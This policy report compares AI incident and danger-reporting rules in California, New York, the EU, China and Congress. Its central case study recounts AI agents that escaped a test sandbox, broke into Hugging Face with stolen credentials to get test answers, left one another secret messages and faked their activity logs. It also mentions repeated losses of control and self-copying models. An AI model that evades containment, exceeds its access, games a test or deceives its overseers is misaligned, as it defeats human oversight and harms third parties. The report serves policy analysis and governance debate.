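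The record of voluntary warnings doesn't show whether developers can be relied on to decide for themselves when to tell. Anthropic's briefings to officials on its Mythos model and the two companies' reports about encryption show that developers will pass on some alarming findings unprompted. But reporting the encryption weaknesses did the companies relatively little harm. A company would have more reason to withhold a finding that obliged it to shelve its own best product, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if it had done so.

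### Whether the burden falls evenly

A voluntary system may also penalise the companies that take it most seriously. Suppose two developers notice similar warning signs in their newest models. One tells the government and spends a month answering questions, while the other says nothing, releases its model and takes the customers. The first company then has less reason to tell the government the next time it finds something.

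The accord covers only its six signatories, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers whose models trail the American leaders by a few months. Nolan's sources also believe the June framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exempt the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that concern Washington most.

Smaller American companies have the opposite complaint. They fear that customers will come to prefer models that look "government-approved", which would put companies left out of the arrangement at a disadvantage. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His criticism is awkward for supporters of the voluntary approach because he also dislikes heavy regulation. A developer that cannot safely decline is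 no longer really deciding for itself, and it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

Defenders of the current system point out that a review of at most 30 days limits what a cooperative company can lose. They add that the deadlines agreed on 3 December are the same for all six signatories, which have also promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards. They also note that a US law would do little about a Chinese company that trained a model in China and posted it online. These answers are fairly convincing for audits and testing, which every company can do by the same date, but less so for an unexpected finding that only one company has.

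### Companies that want binding rules

Several companies that benefit from this discretion have said it should not last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described the accord as "a start". Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

OpenAI had gone further in June, when it proposed a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company proposed a "reverse federalism" in which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws. OpenAI also wanted the civilian scientists at CAISI, rather than the NSA, to oversee the safety of frontier models. Altman nevertheless wrote that the executive order Trump signed the same week "gets the balance right". His praise is hard to reconcile with the company's position on who should do the testing, although a company might reasonably welcome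 a voluntary order while it waits for a law.

Lehane also worried that companies would not know how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA. "When do you hit the capability threshold?" he asked in an interview with Politico. A company that prefers a published rule to an official's discretion may want certainty as much as safety. It may also want one federal law instead of differing state laws.

Microsoft has since made the bluntest request. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that companies and countries are in a race "being run without rules" and that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release: "It is time to make that testing mandatory under the rule of law". Such a rule would burden the leading developer most, so it would burden Microsoft less than OpenAI or Anthropic for as long as Microsoft's own models are behind theirs.

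Mandatory testing would still not require a developer to report what its own staff had found. OpenAI's proposal comes closer to requiring this. If the state laws Congress codified included California's and New York's, developers nationwide would have a federal duty to report critical safety incidents.

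## The view that the law should require reports of defined incidents

Under a federal duty of that kind, a company that experienced a listed event would have to report it, whatever its executives thought of the danger.

### Why supporters start from events

An incident leaves evidence that outsiders can check. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had its own records, so an investigator could have reconstructed much of the attack even if OpenAI had denied everything. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a researcher's private estimate that a model has a 2 percent chance of escaping.

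Defining the incidents also makes deadlines enforceable. If a company learns of a theft on 1 March and reports it on 1 April, a court can compare those dates with the deadline. Companies also know what they must report, at least when the list is well written. An engineer who finds a problem can check it against the definitions, whereas under a duty to report "serious dangers" she would have to argue with colleagues about what counts as serious.

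A list also distributes the burden of disclosure more evenly, because every developer has to report the same events. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that governments know far less about AI than the companies do, and that real events can settle disputes about how dangerous it is.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a related dilemma in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act before they have evidence, and may leave people exposed if they wait. A law that mainly produces evidence lets governments do something useful in the meantime.

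### The rules compared

The table sets out three sets of AI rules, along with China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which apply to network operators in general.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | US$1 million per violation |
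| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | US$1 million for a first violation, US$3 million for later ones |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice | A serious incident occurs. Under the code, the clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and 2 to 15 days in the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
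| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025 | A network operator has an incident of the "relatively major" grade or worse | Provincial cyberspace office, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Depends on other laws, with heavier punishment if late or concealed reports lead to grave harm |

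### California's four kinds of incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
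4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The first three kinds of incident all require harm. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have nothing to report under the first kind until somebody was hurt. Financial loss alone isn't enough for the first or third kind. The second ordinarily requires harm on the scale set by the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the US$1 billion threshold.

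The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The 24-hour deadline applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it does not cover every emergency. Suppose a criminal steals a model's weights and starts using the model to design a pathogen. The theft does not fit the first definition until the theft or the pathogen hurts someone, so the 24-hour deadline arguably does not apply before then. In practice, the shorter deadline mostly speeds up reports of harm that is still going on.

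The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law applies this power to incident reports and reports from employees, but not to the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers file. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, but the office can choose whether to review such reports.

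Two less noticed provisions affect what Washington might learn. The office can let companies comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, so if such a rule existed, they could report to one recipient instead of two. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a company doing secret work for the NSA might not have to report incidents in that work to California.

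Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is. The maximum, US$1 million, is less than a millionth of the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. A company that cared only about money would pay it to avoid a damaging report, so the law relies more on lawyers' caution and fear of exposure than on the fine.

### Why New York's clock starts earlier

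New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York's RAISE Act therefore covers the same events as California's law, but it requires companies to report them sooner.

The California and New York deadlines differ both in length and in when they start to run. Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's computers and a patient is injured. On day 2 the developer's engineers see logs that strongly suggest their model was responsible. On day 20 an outside firm confirms it. In California the company can argue that it "discovered" the incident on day 20, which would make its report due on day 35. In New York the logs probably support a reasonable belief on day 2, so the report is due on day 5.

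"Reasonable belief" is also harder to manipulate. The deadline starts to run once the company has facts that would lead a sensible person to think an incident has happened, so its executives cannot postpone it by declining to reach a conclusion. Congress used similar wording in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which also sets a deadline of 72 hours. But some reports will turn out to be wrong. A company may blame its own model on day 5 and find on day 20 that a human hacker was responsible. Regulators will have to tolerate such mistakes if they want early reports.

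An engineer who is 99 percent sure that a model will injure someone next week still has no duty to report, because nothing has happened yet.

### The European deadlines

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay". The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns that phrase into specific deadlines. A developer's first report is due within:

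- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

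The 5-day category matters most here because it applies even if no one is injured. European regulators should learn of stolen weights within a week, while a Californian regulator might never be told. The code also covers a model that copies its own weights to an outside server.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 also binds developers who do not sign, and they must show their compliance in some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties and impose fines on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves began. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer with US$30 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to US$900 million.

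### China's rule for officials

California allows its officials to pass a report on, but China's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures* (2025) require officials to do so in serious cases. When a provincial cyberspace office receives a report of a "major" or "particularly major" incident, it must inform the national Cyberspace Administration within an hour. For critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator must inform the Cyberspace Administration and the national police ministry within half an hour.

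The Cyberspace Administration also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so a report of a grave incident should get close to him within hours, though the measures don't guarantee that he hears of it. They also grade incidents largely by damage, such as the amount of data leaked or money lost, and would not cover a worrying laboratory result. But a legislature worried about reports getting stuck at an agency could set a deadline for the agency too, as these measures do.

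### What happened at Hugging Face, and what OpenAI disclosed

The July breach is the best available test of the American definitions because it was serious and public and happened while SB 53 was in force.

According to KQED, OpenAI tested the models' hacking skills in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

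The public learned about this in stages:

- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. It did not say whose agent it was.
- On 20 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which an unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.
- On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other as a more capable model that it had not released.
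- In August it disclosed more at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.
- On 26 August it released its internal investigation, as KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports.

An independent report by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, also published in late August, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI had limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website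 in May, which the company had not disclosed.

A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but accounts of the statement do not name an official or give a date, so it is unclear whether the federal government knew before the public did.

### SB 53 applied to the breach

At a hearing in the state assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The first three definitions are easy to rule out:

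- The first requires someone to have tampered with or taken a frontier model's weights. The agents were after test answers, and nobody was physically hurt.
- The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk. Nothing published about the breach suggests damage anywhere near US$1 billion.
- The third fits the breach best in ordinary language. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in some sense, but the definition also requires death or bodily injury.

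Arnold and Llerena break the fourth into separate conditions. A report would be due only if all of them were met.

An incident meets the law's definition only if the models used deception against their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought one could argue that they had, because the models had tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done. The August report found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which made the case considerably stronger. A developer monitors its agents largely through such logs, so faking them looks like the kind of deception the law describes.

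The behaviour must also fall "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena lean towards the view that it doesn't, which fits the wording better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while the test was meant to measure hacking. If the exception covered anything that went wrong during any evaluation, a company could avoid reporting by labelling its riskiest work a test.

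Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the breach caused limited financial loss and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that carry out unsupervised cyberattacks or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both, though not on a catastrophic scale. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a small break-in is evidence of a much larger one to come.

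Given the facts that emerged in August, a good lawyer could argue that OpenAI should have reported the breach. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI released its investigation, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His office showed no sign of changing its position afterwards. It told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI firm.

The breach therefore weakens the claim that companies know what a list requires of them. The three definitions that depend on harm are fairly clear and cover very little. The fourth covers more, but a company can't apply it without determining the purpose of its model's behavior and how much the risk has grown. Arnold and Llerena object that an incident report is supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense to make reporting depend on already having it.

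The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report. Its short form has a question about whether an incident involved internal use of the model, but none about how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so people outside government might have learned nothing.

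### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices, and also calls the company a public nuisance. She does not mention SB 53 among the grounds.

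According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped. Bonta's office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications.

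OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, which partly supports this last point. But the point does not address the complaint that OpenAI withheld the full list.

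No court has yet tested these claims, and the figure of 80 may include minor episodes that OpenAI stopped within minutes. But if the figure is even roughly right, OpenAI could have lost control 80 times without owing the state a report under SB 53's "loss of control" category, provided that nobody was hurt.

The state is asking for US$2,500 per violation, as well as restitution and an order to stop the practices. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would bring a penalty of US$200,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far higher. The lawsuit shows that a state doesn't need an AI reporting law to punish a company after an incident. But Bonta sued four months after the breach, too late to help a leader who has to decide what to do the week it happens.

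### Whether a rule based on harm comes too late

Critics of this view object that a duty to report that begins only after harm occurs is badly suited to catastrophes. It works for dangers that cause small accidents first, because regulators can investigate one reported injury and prevent the next hundred. But if the first injury comes from an engineered pathogen that is already spreading, the report will reach the government no sooner than the news does. As Arnold and Llerena point out, governments would learn little they didn't already know from a law that covers only massive damage.

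Supporters can reply that this is a flaw in the present lists and that legislators can add near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. American aviation rules already cover near misses. An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if the plane lands safely.

Earlier AI bills took the same approach. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that New York's original 2025 bill covered events that showed an increased risk before any harm occurred. These included the escape of model weights, a critical failure of a developer's controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar list and a 72-hour deadline. State senator Scott Wiener, who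 wrote it, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is probably right, since agents that break out of a sandbox and attack another company have acted on their own and defeated their developer's controls. Lawmakers evidently knew how to write such a rule, but in California they removed it from the later bill under pressure from industry.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring would be valuable, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and it was Hugging Face that caught the July attack. But OpenAI defines the incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose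 that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face breach almost exactly. It would not cover a model that took over much of OpenAI's own network and stopped there, an incident that might alarm a president more.

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test. They would require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures at a company. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they did no harm. They would let an agency revise the list, since any fixed list will become outdated. They would also keep the first notice short and allow the full report to follow once the company has dealt with the emergency.

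A wider list means more reports. If six companies each had 80 losses of control a year, an agency would receive about nine reports a week. A small expert staff could read them all, but no head of government could, so someone would have to choose which ones to pass on. A broad test also gives up some of the clarity that attracts people to this view, because "likely to change what the government believes" is harder to apply under pressure than "someone died".

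California seems to be moving towards stricter rules. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Until such plans become binding, the definitions in SB 53 determine what a developer must report as an incident.

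Adding near misses to the list of reportable incidents would make this view considerably stronger, but the list would still cover only events. A good list would have covered the escape in July, but not the weaknesses in encryption, which researchers found while nothing was going wrong, or a model that copied itself to a fake server in 3 of 1,000 simulated runs.

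## The view that the law should require reports of dangerous findings before any harm

Some people want the law to cover findings like these two as well. Their proposals would require a company to report a serious danger when it learned of it, even if nothing had gone wrong.

### Why supporters don't want to wait for an incident

Some catastrophes, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, may happen without a smaller accident first to learn from. A criminal or foreign government that broke widely used encryption would keep it secret and continue reading messages, so the first incident might go unnoticed.

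The argument is weaker for loss of control. AI agents repeatedly escaped from their developers' test environments in 2026 without killing anyone, so a rule that covered near misses would have given governments plenty of warning. Nobody knows whether more capable models will also fail harmlessly at first.

Preparation also takes time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details of the weaknesses in encryption, need until 2027 to finish moving their own systems. Suppose a country needs 12 months to prepare for a danger that will arrive 10 months after a company discovers it. The country will be two months short if the company reports at once, and 11 months short if it waits nine months.

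Before any harm occurs, only the developer has the evidence, because nobody outside the company can see its test logs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote in a letter to Senate leaders that outsiders, including legislators, cannot really tell what unreleased models are capable of. They asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Audits would expose some findings, but an auditor who visits once a year may arrive months after the staff first became worried.

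### Two proposals from 2024

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers regularly share three kinds of information:

- Development and deployment: current and upcoming training runs, how the company trains its models and what people use them for. Only government bodies would receive this.
- Risks and harms: the results of safety tests, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception, power-seeking or self-replication. Government bodies, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive this.
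- Mitigations: safeguards, security and internal procedures, including cases where they failed. These would go to the same three groups.

A worrying test result would therefore reach a company's competitors as well as officials. Competitors are included because one of them may be about to train a similar model. Only developers that contribute reports would receive them, so that companies can't take information without giving any. The company's name would be removed from the reports sent to competitors but not from those sent to government bodies with good security.

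Sharing such findings widely would sometimes be a mistake. One of the proposal's examples is evidence that a model can compromise cryptographic systems, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. A developer that followed the proposal literally would have told its rivals and a panel of outside experts that widely used encryption was weak. The proposal does let companies send dangerous details to only some government bodies, but it would also have to let them withhold those details from competitors.

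Kolt and his co-authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, thought the scheme could start as voluntary and later become law. They left open whether developers should report a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Their list of possible American recipients included the National Security Council, which the president chairs, but they did not say when a report should go there rather than to a technical agency.

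O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, concentrated on the route a report would take. They borrowed from the way cybersecurity researchers report software flaws privately before publishing them. Their scheme has three roles:

1. A finder discovers that a model has an ability that threatens public safety. The finder may be the developer or an independent researcher.
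2. A coordinator inside the US government receives the evidence, checks it and passes on the reports that deserve attention.
3. Defenders act on them. These are mostly agencies responsible for a field such as biosecurity, but they can also be AI companies or firms that rent out computing power.

They wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. Either the president or Congress would choose a lead agency for each kind of danger. Their definition of dangerous abilities included evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", so evidence that a model could escape would qualify. They also suggested reporting a model's tendency to cause extreme harm, even though a tendency is not strictly an ability.

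In one scenario described by O'Brien and his co-authors, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The case for reporting is easy to make here because officials know what to do with the report, but it is harder for a model that might escape. O'Brien and his co-authors acknowledge that no agency was clearly responsible for dangers such as deception or autonomous behaviour, so a coordinator could have received a good report and had nobody suitable to pass it to.

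### What governments have required so far

The United States briefly had such a duty. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry, to order companies to report on their most powerful models. According to Kolt and colleagues, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on genetic sequences. Developers had to tell the federal government about the models' training, who held the model weights and the results of adversarial tests. The tests listed in the order included one for whether a model could copy or spread itself.

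Under the order, a company could not withhold a bad result just because no one had been hurt. But the order did not specify what a report should contain. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to set up quarterly reporting, and had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The requirement lasted less than 15 months, too short a time to show whether companies would have reported candidly or whether anyone would have acted on the reports.

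California's SB 53 now contains the nearest American equivalent. Large developers (those with more than US$500 million in annual revenue) must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

The duty applies to assessments in general, whether reassuring or alarming, so a developer cannot excuse silence by saying that a result was not bad enough to report. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a true summary can still be uninformative. "We assessed the risk of loss of control and judged it to be low" might be an honest account of a test in which the model escaped 10 times. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and its power to forward incident reports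 does not cover the summaries.

European rules should give officials much more detail than a Californian summary, but at a later stage. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This notice tells officials that the model exists but not what the company has found in it. Under the Code of Practice, the developer then gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report describes the serious risks, the tests and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must update it if those reasons no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models. But the report may arrive on the day of release, after the company has used the model internally for months, and a company that never releases the model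 in Europe doesn't have to send one.

The nearest equivalents in current federal policy are the Treasury's voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws and the NSA's idea of a first look at code-breaking results. The clearinghouse resembles O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator.

### The bills before Congress in 2026

The bill closest to this view comes from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Moran (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would give a developer seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something on the bill's list has occurred. Despite the title, much of the list consists of findings:

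- behaviour in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its testers, resist shutdown or get access it should not have
- abilities that could greatly help people to attack important software or infrastructure, or to build weapons of mass destruction
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety
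- near misses that the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent

The list also includes the theft of model weights and some attempted thefts. The secretary could add to it and would decide which models the law covers. The maximum penalty is US$2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence.

The weaknesses in encryption would probably have qualified, because the bill mentions the discovery of vulnerabilities in "widely used digital infrastructure". If the bill had been law, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a week to report them. The secretary would then have had to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or already causing harm. The bill doesn't require anyone to tell the president, perhaps because Moran assumed a cabinet member would.

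Other bills stay closer to incidents but do not require harm. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require reports of any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. The July text cut the deadline from the 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. A House draft from June would also have required developers to report potential hazards found by their licensed outside auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The auditors would then have made the first judgement instead of the company, but only about dangers they noticed.

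The best-known proposal is Senator Mark Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the board would set enforceable technical standards for AI developers. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

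The bill goes further than one Warner proposed in July. *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would have given an NSA centre access to models, including their weights, 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, called this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Developers could have chosen whether to report incidents, but the July bill covered suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. It also defined a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment. If the new bill used that definition for its compulsory reports, developers would have to report many events that had hurt nobody.

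On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent. This procedure avoids a vote, but a single senator can stop it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call, he said that:

- the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges"
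- federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws"
- the United States was in an economic and ideological race with China
- Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner"

None of these reasons concerns incident reporting. Cruz's complaint about haste was reasonable, because the bill did not yet have a number and he was being asked to let it pass without a vote. He said he shared the worries about safety and was writing his own bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that talks between the parties had stalled. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner said he would keep pushing.

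Newer bills focus on testing and approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: a bipartisan draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. A year earlier, Senator Josh Hawley proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department, with fines of at least US$1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

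A regulator that can block a release has considerable power to ask a company what it knows, but waiting until the release to ask may be too late.

### A chemical law that already works this way

American chemical companies have had to report dangerous findings for half a century. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, they must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless they know that the EPA already has the information.

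The EPA's guidance answers several questions that an AI law would also raise:

- "Immediately" means within 30 calendar days for most findings. A company must report emergency contamination at once.
- The evidence does not have to be conclusive. A company that waits for a second study to confirm the first is breaking the law.
- Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how probable it is. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure the company needs before it must report.
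- The company may not take account of the chemical's economic benefits when it decides whether a risk is substantial.

A company that finds unexpected tumours in laboratory rats may therefore have to report them even if no customer has fallen ill. Congress, the courts and the industry have worked with this standard since the 1970s, so it is hard to argue that a duty based on reasonable belief is unworkable in principle.

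The number of reports has been manageable. The Intercept reported in November 2021 that the EPA had received at least 1,240 since January 2019, or roughly 36 a month from an industry with thousands of companies. If an expert spent two days on each, four or five people could read them all.

The duty has also failed badly. In 1991 the EPA offered to limit penalties for companies that searched their files for overdue reports, and more than 100 companies handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. These companies had either misunderstood the law for 15 years or decided that nobody would check.

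By 1981 DuPont had evidence that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, but it did not report this. The EPA received the evidence two decades later from a lawyer who was suing the company. In 2005 DuPont settled for a penalty of US$10.25 million and US$6.25 million in environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law, but it was trivial for a company of DuPont's size.

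The EPA has also failed at times to make reports accessible. According to the Intercept, it had published only one of those 1,240 reports, and some of its own scientists could not easily find the rest. It resumed publishing them in 2022.

AI developers would probably find such a rule harder to apply. Toxicologists have standard tests and broadly agree on what a tumour in a rat means, but AI researchers still disagree about how to interpret a model's escape from a mock network. O'Brien and colleagues found that many of the experts they interviewed considered existing definitions of dangerous abilities too vague. The EPA built up its guidance over decades, and an AI regulator would have to build up its own for a technology that changes every few months.

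### A one-in-a-thousand chance under each rule

Suppose that on 1 March a developer finishes 10,000 trials of an unreleased model in a copy of the company's network. The model gets past the controls meant to contain it in 10 of the trials. The staff consider the copy realistic, so they estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model could evade the company's control in a real task of the same kind. The company already uses the model internally and plans to release it in America and Europe on 1 September.

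The table treats the proposals, bills and revoked order as if they were in force.

| Rule | Would the company have to report the result? | Who would be told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues' proposal | Only if it had joined, or the law required it | Government bodies, other participating developers and outside experts | No date set |
| O'Brien and colleagues' proposal | Yes, if Congress made reports compulsory | The federal coordinator, then suitable agencies | Early, but no date set |
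| 2023 executive order, revoked | Yes, as a test result | Commerce Department | Next quarterly round, under the 2024 proposal |
| SB 53's summaries | Yes, if it formed part of an assessment of internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | By about 1 June on the normal schedule |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in the model report | AI Office | By 1 September |
| Moran's bill | Probably | Secretary of Commerce, then ten members of Congress | 8 March, then by 7 April |
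| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not as an incident | Nobody | Never |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Probably not | The board would get the model, but not necessarily the result | 18 July |
| A duty modelled on section 8(e) | Probably | The regulator | By 31 March |

Moran's bill would produce the fastest report, but a company could try to avoid making one. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to produce it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. Here the staff consider their copy of the network realistic, so the exemption should not apply, but a manager who wanted to avoid a report would have an incentive to call the copy unrealistic.

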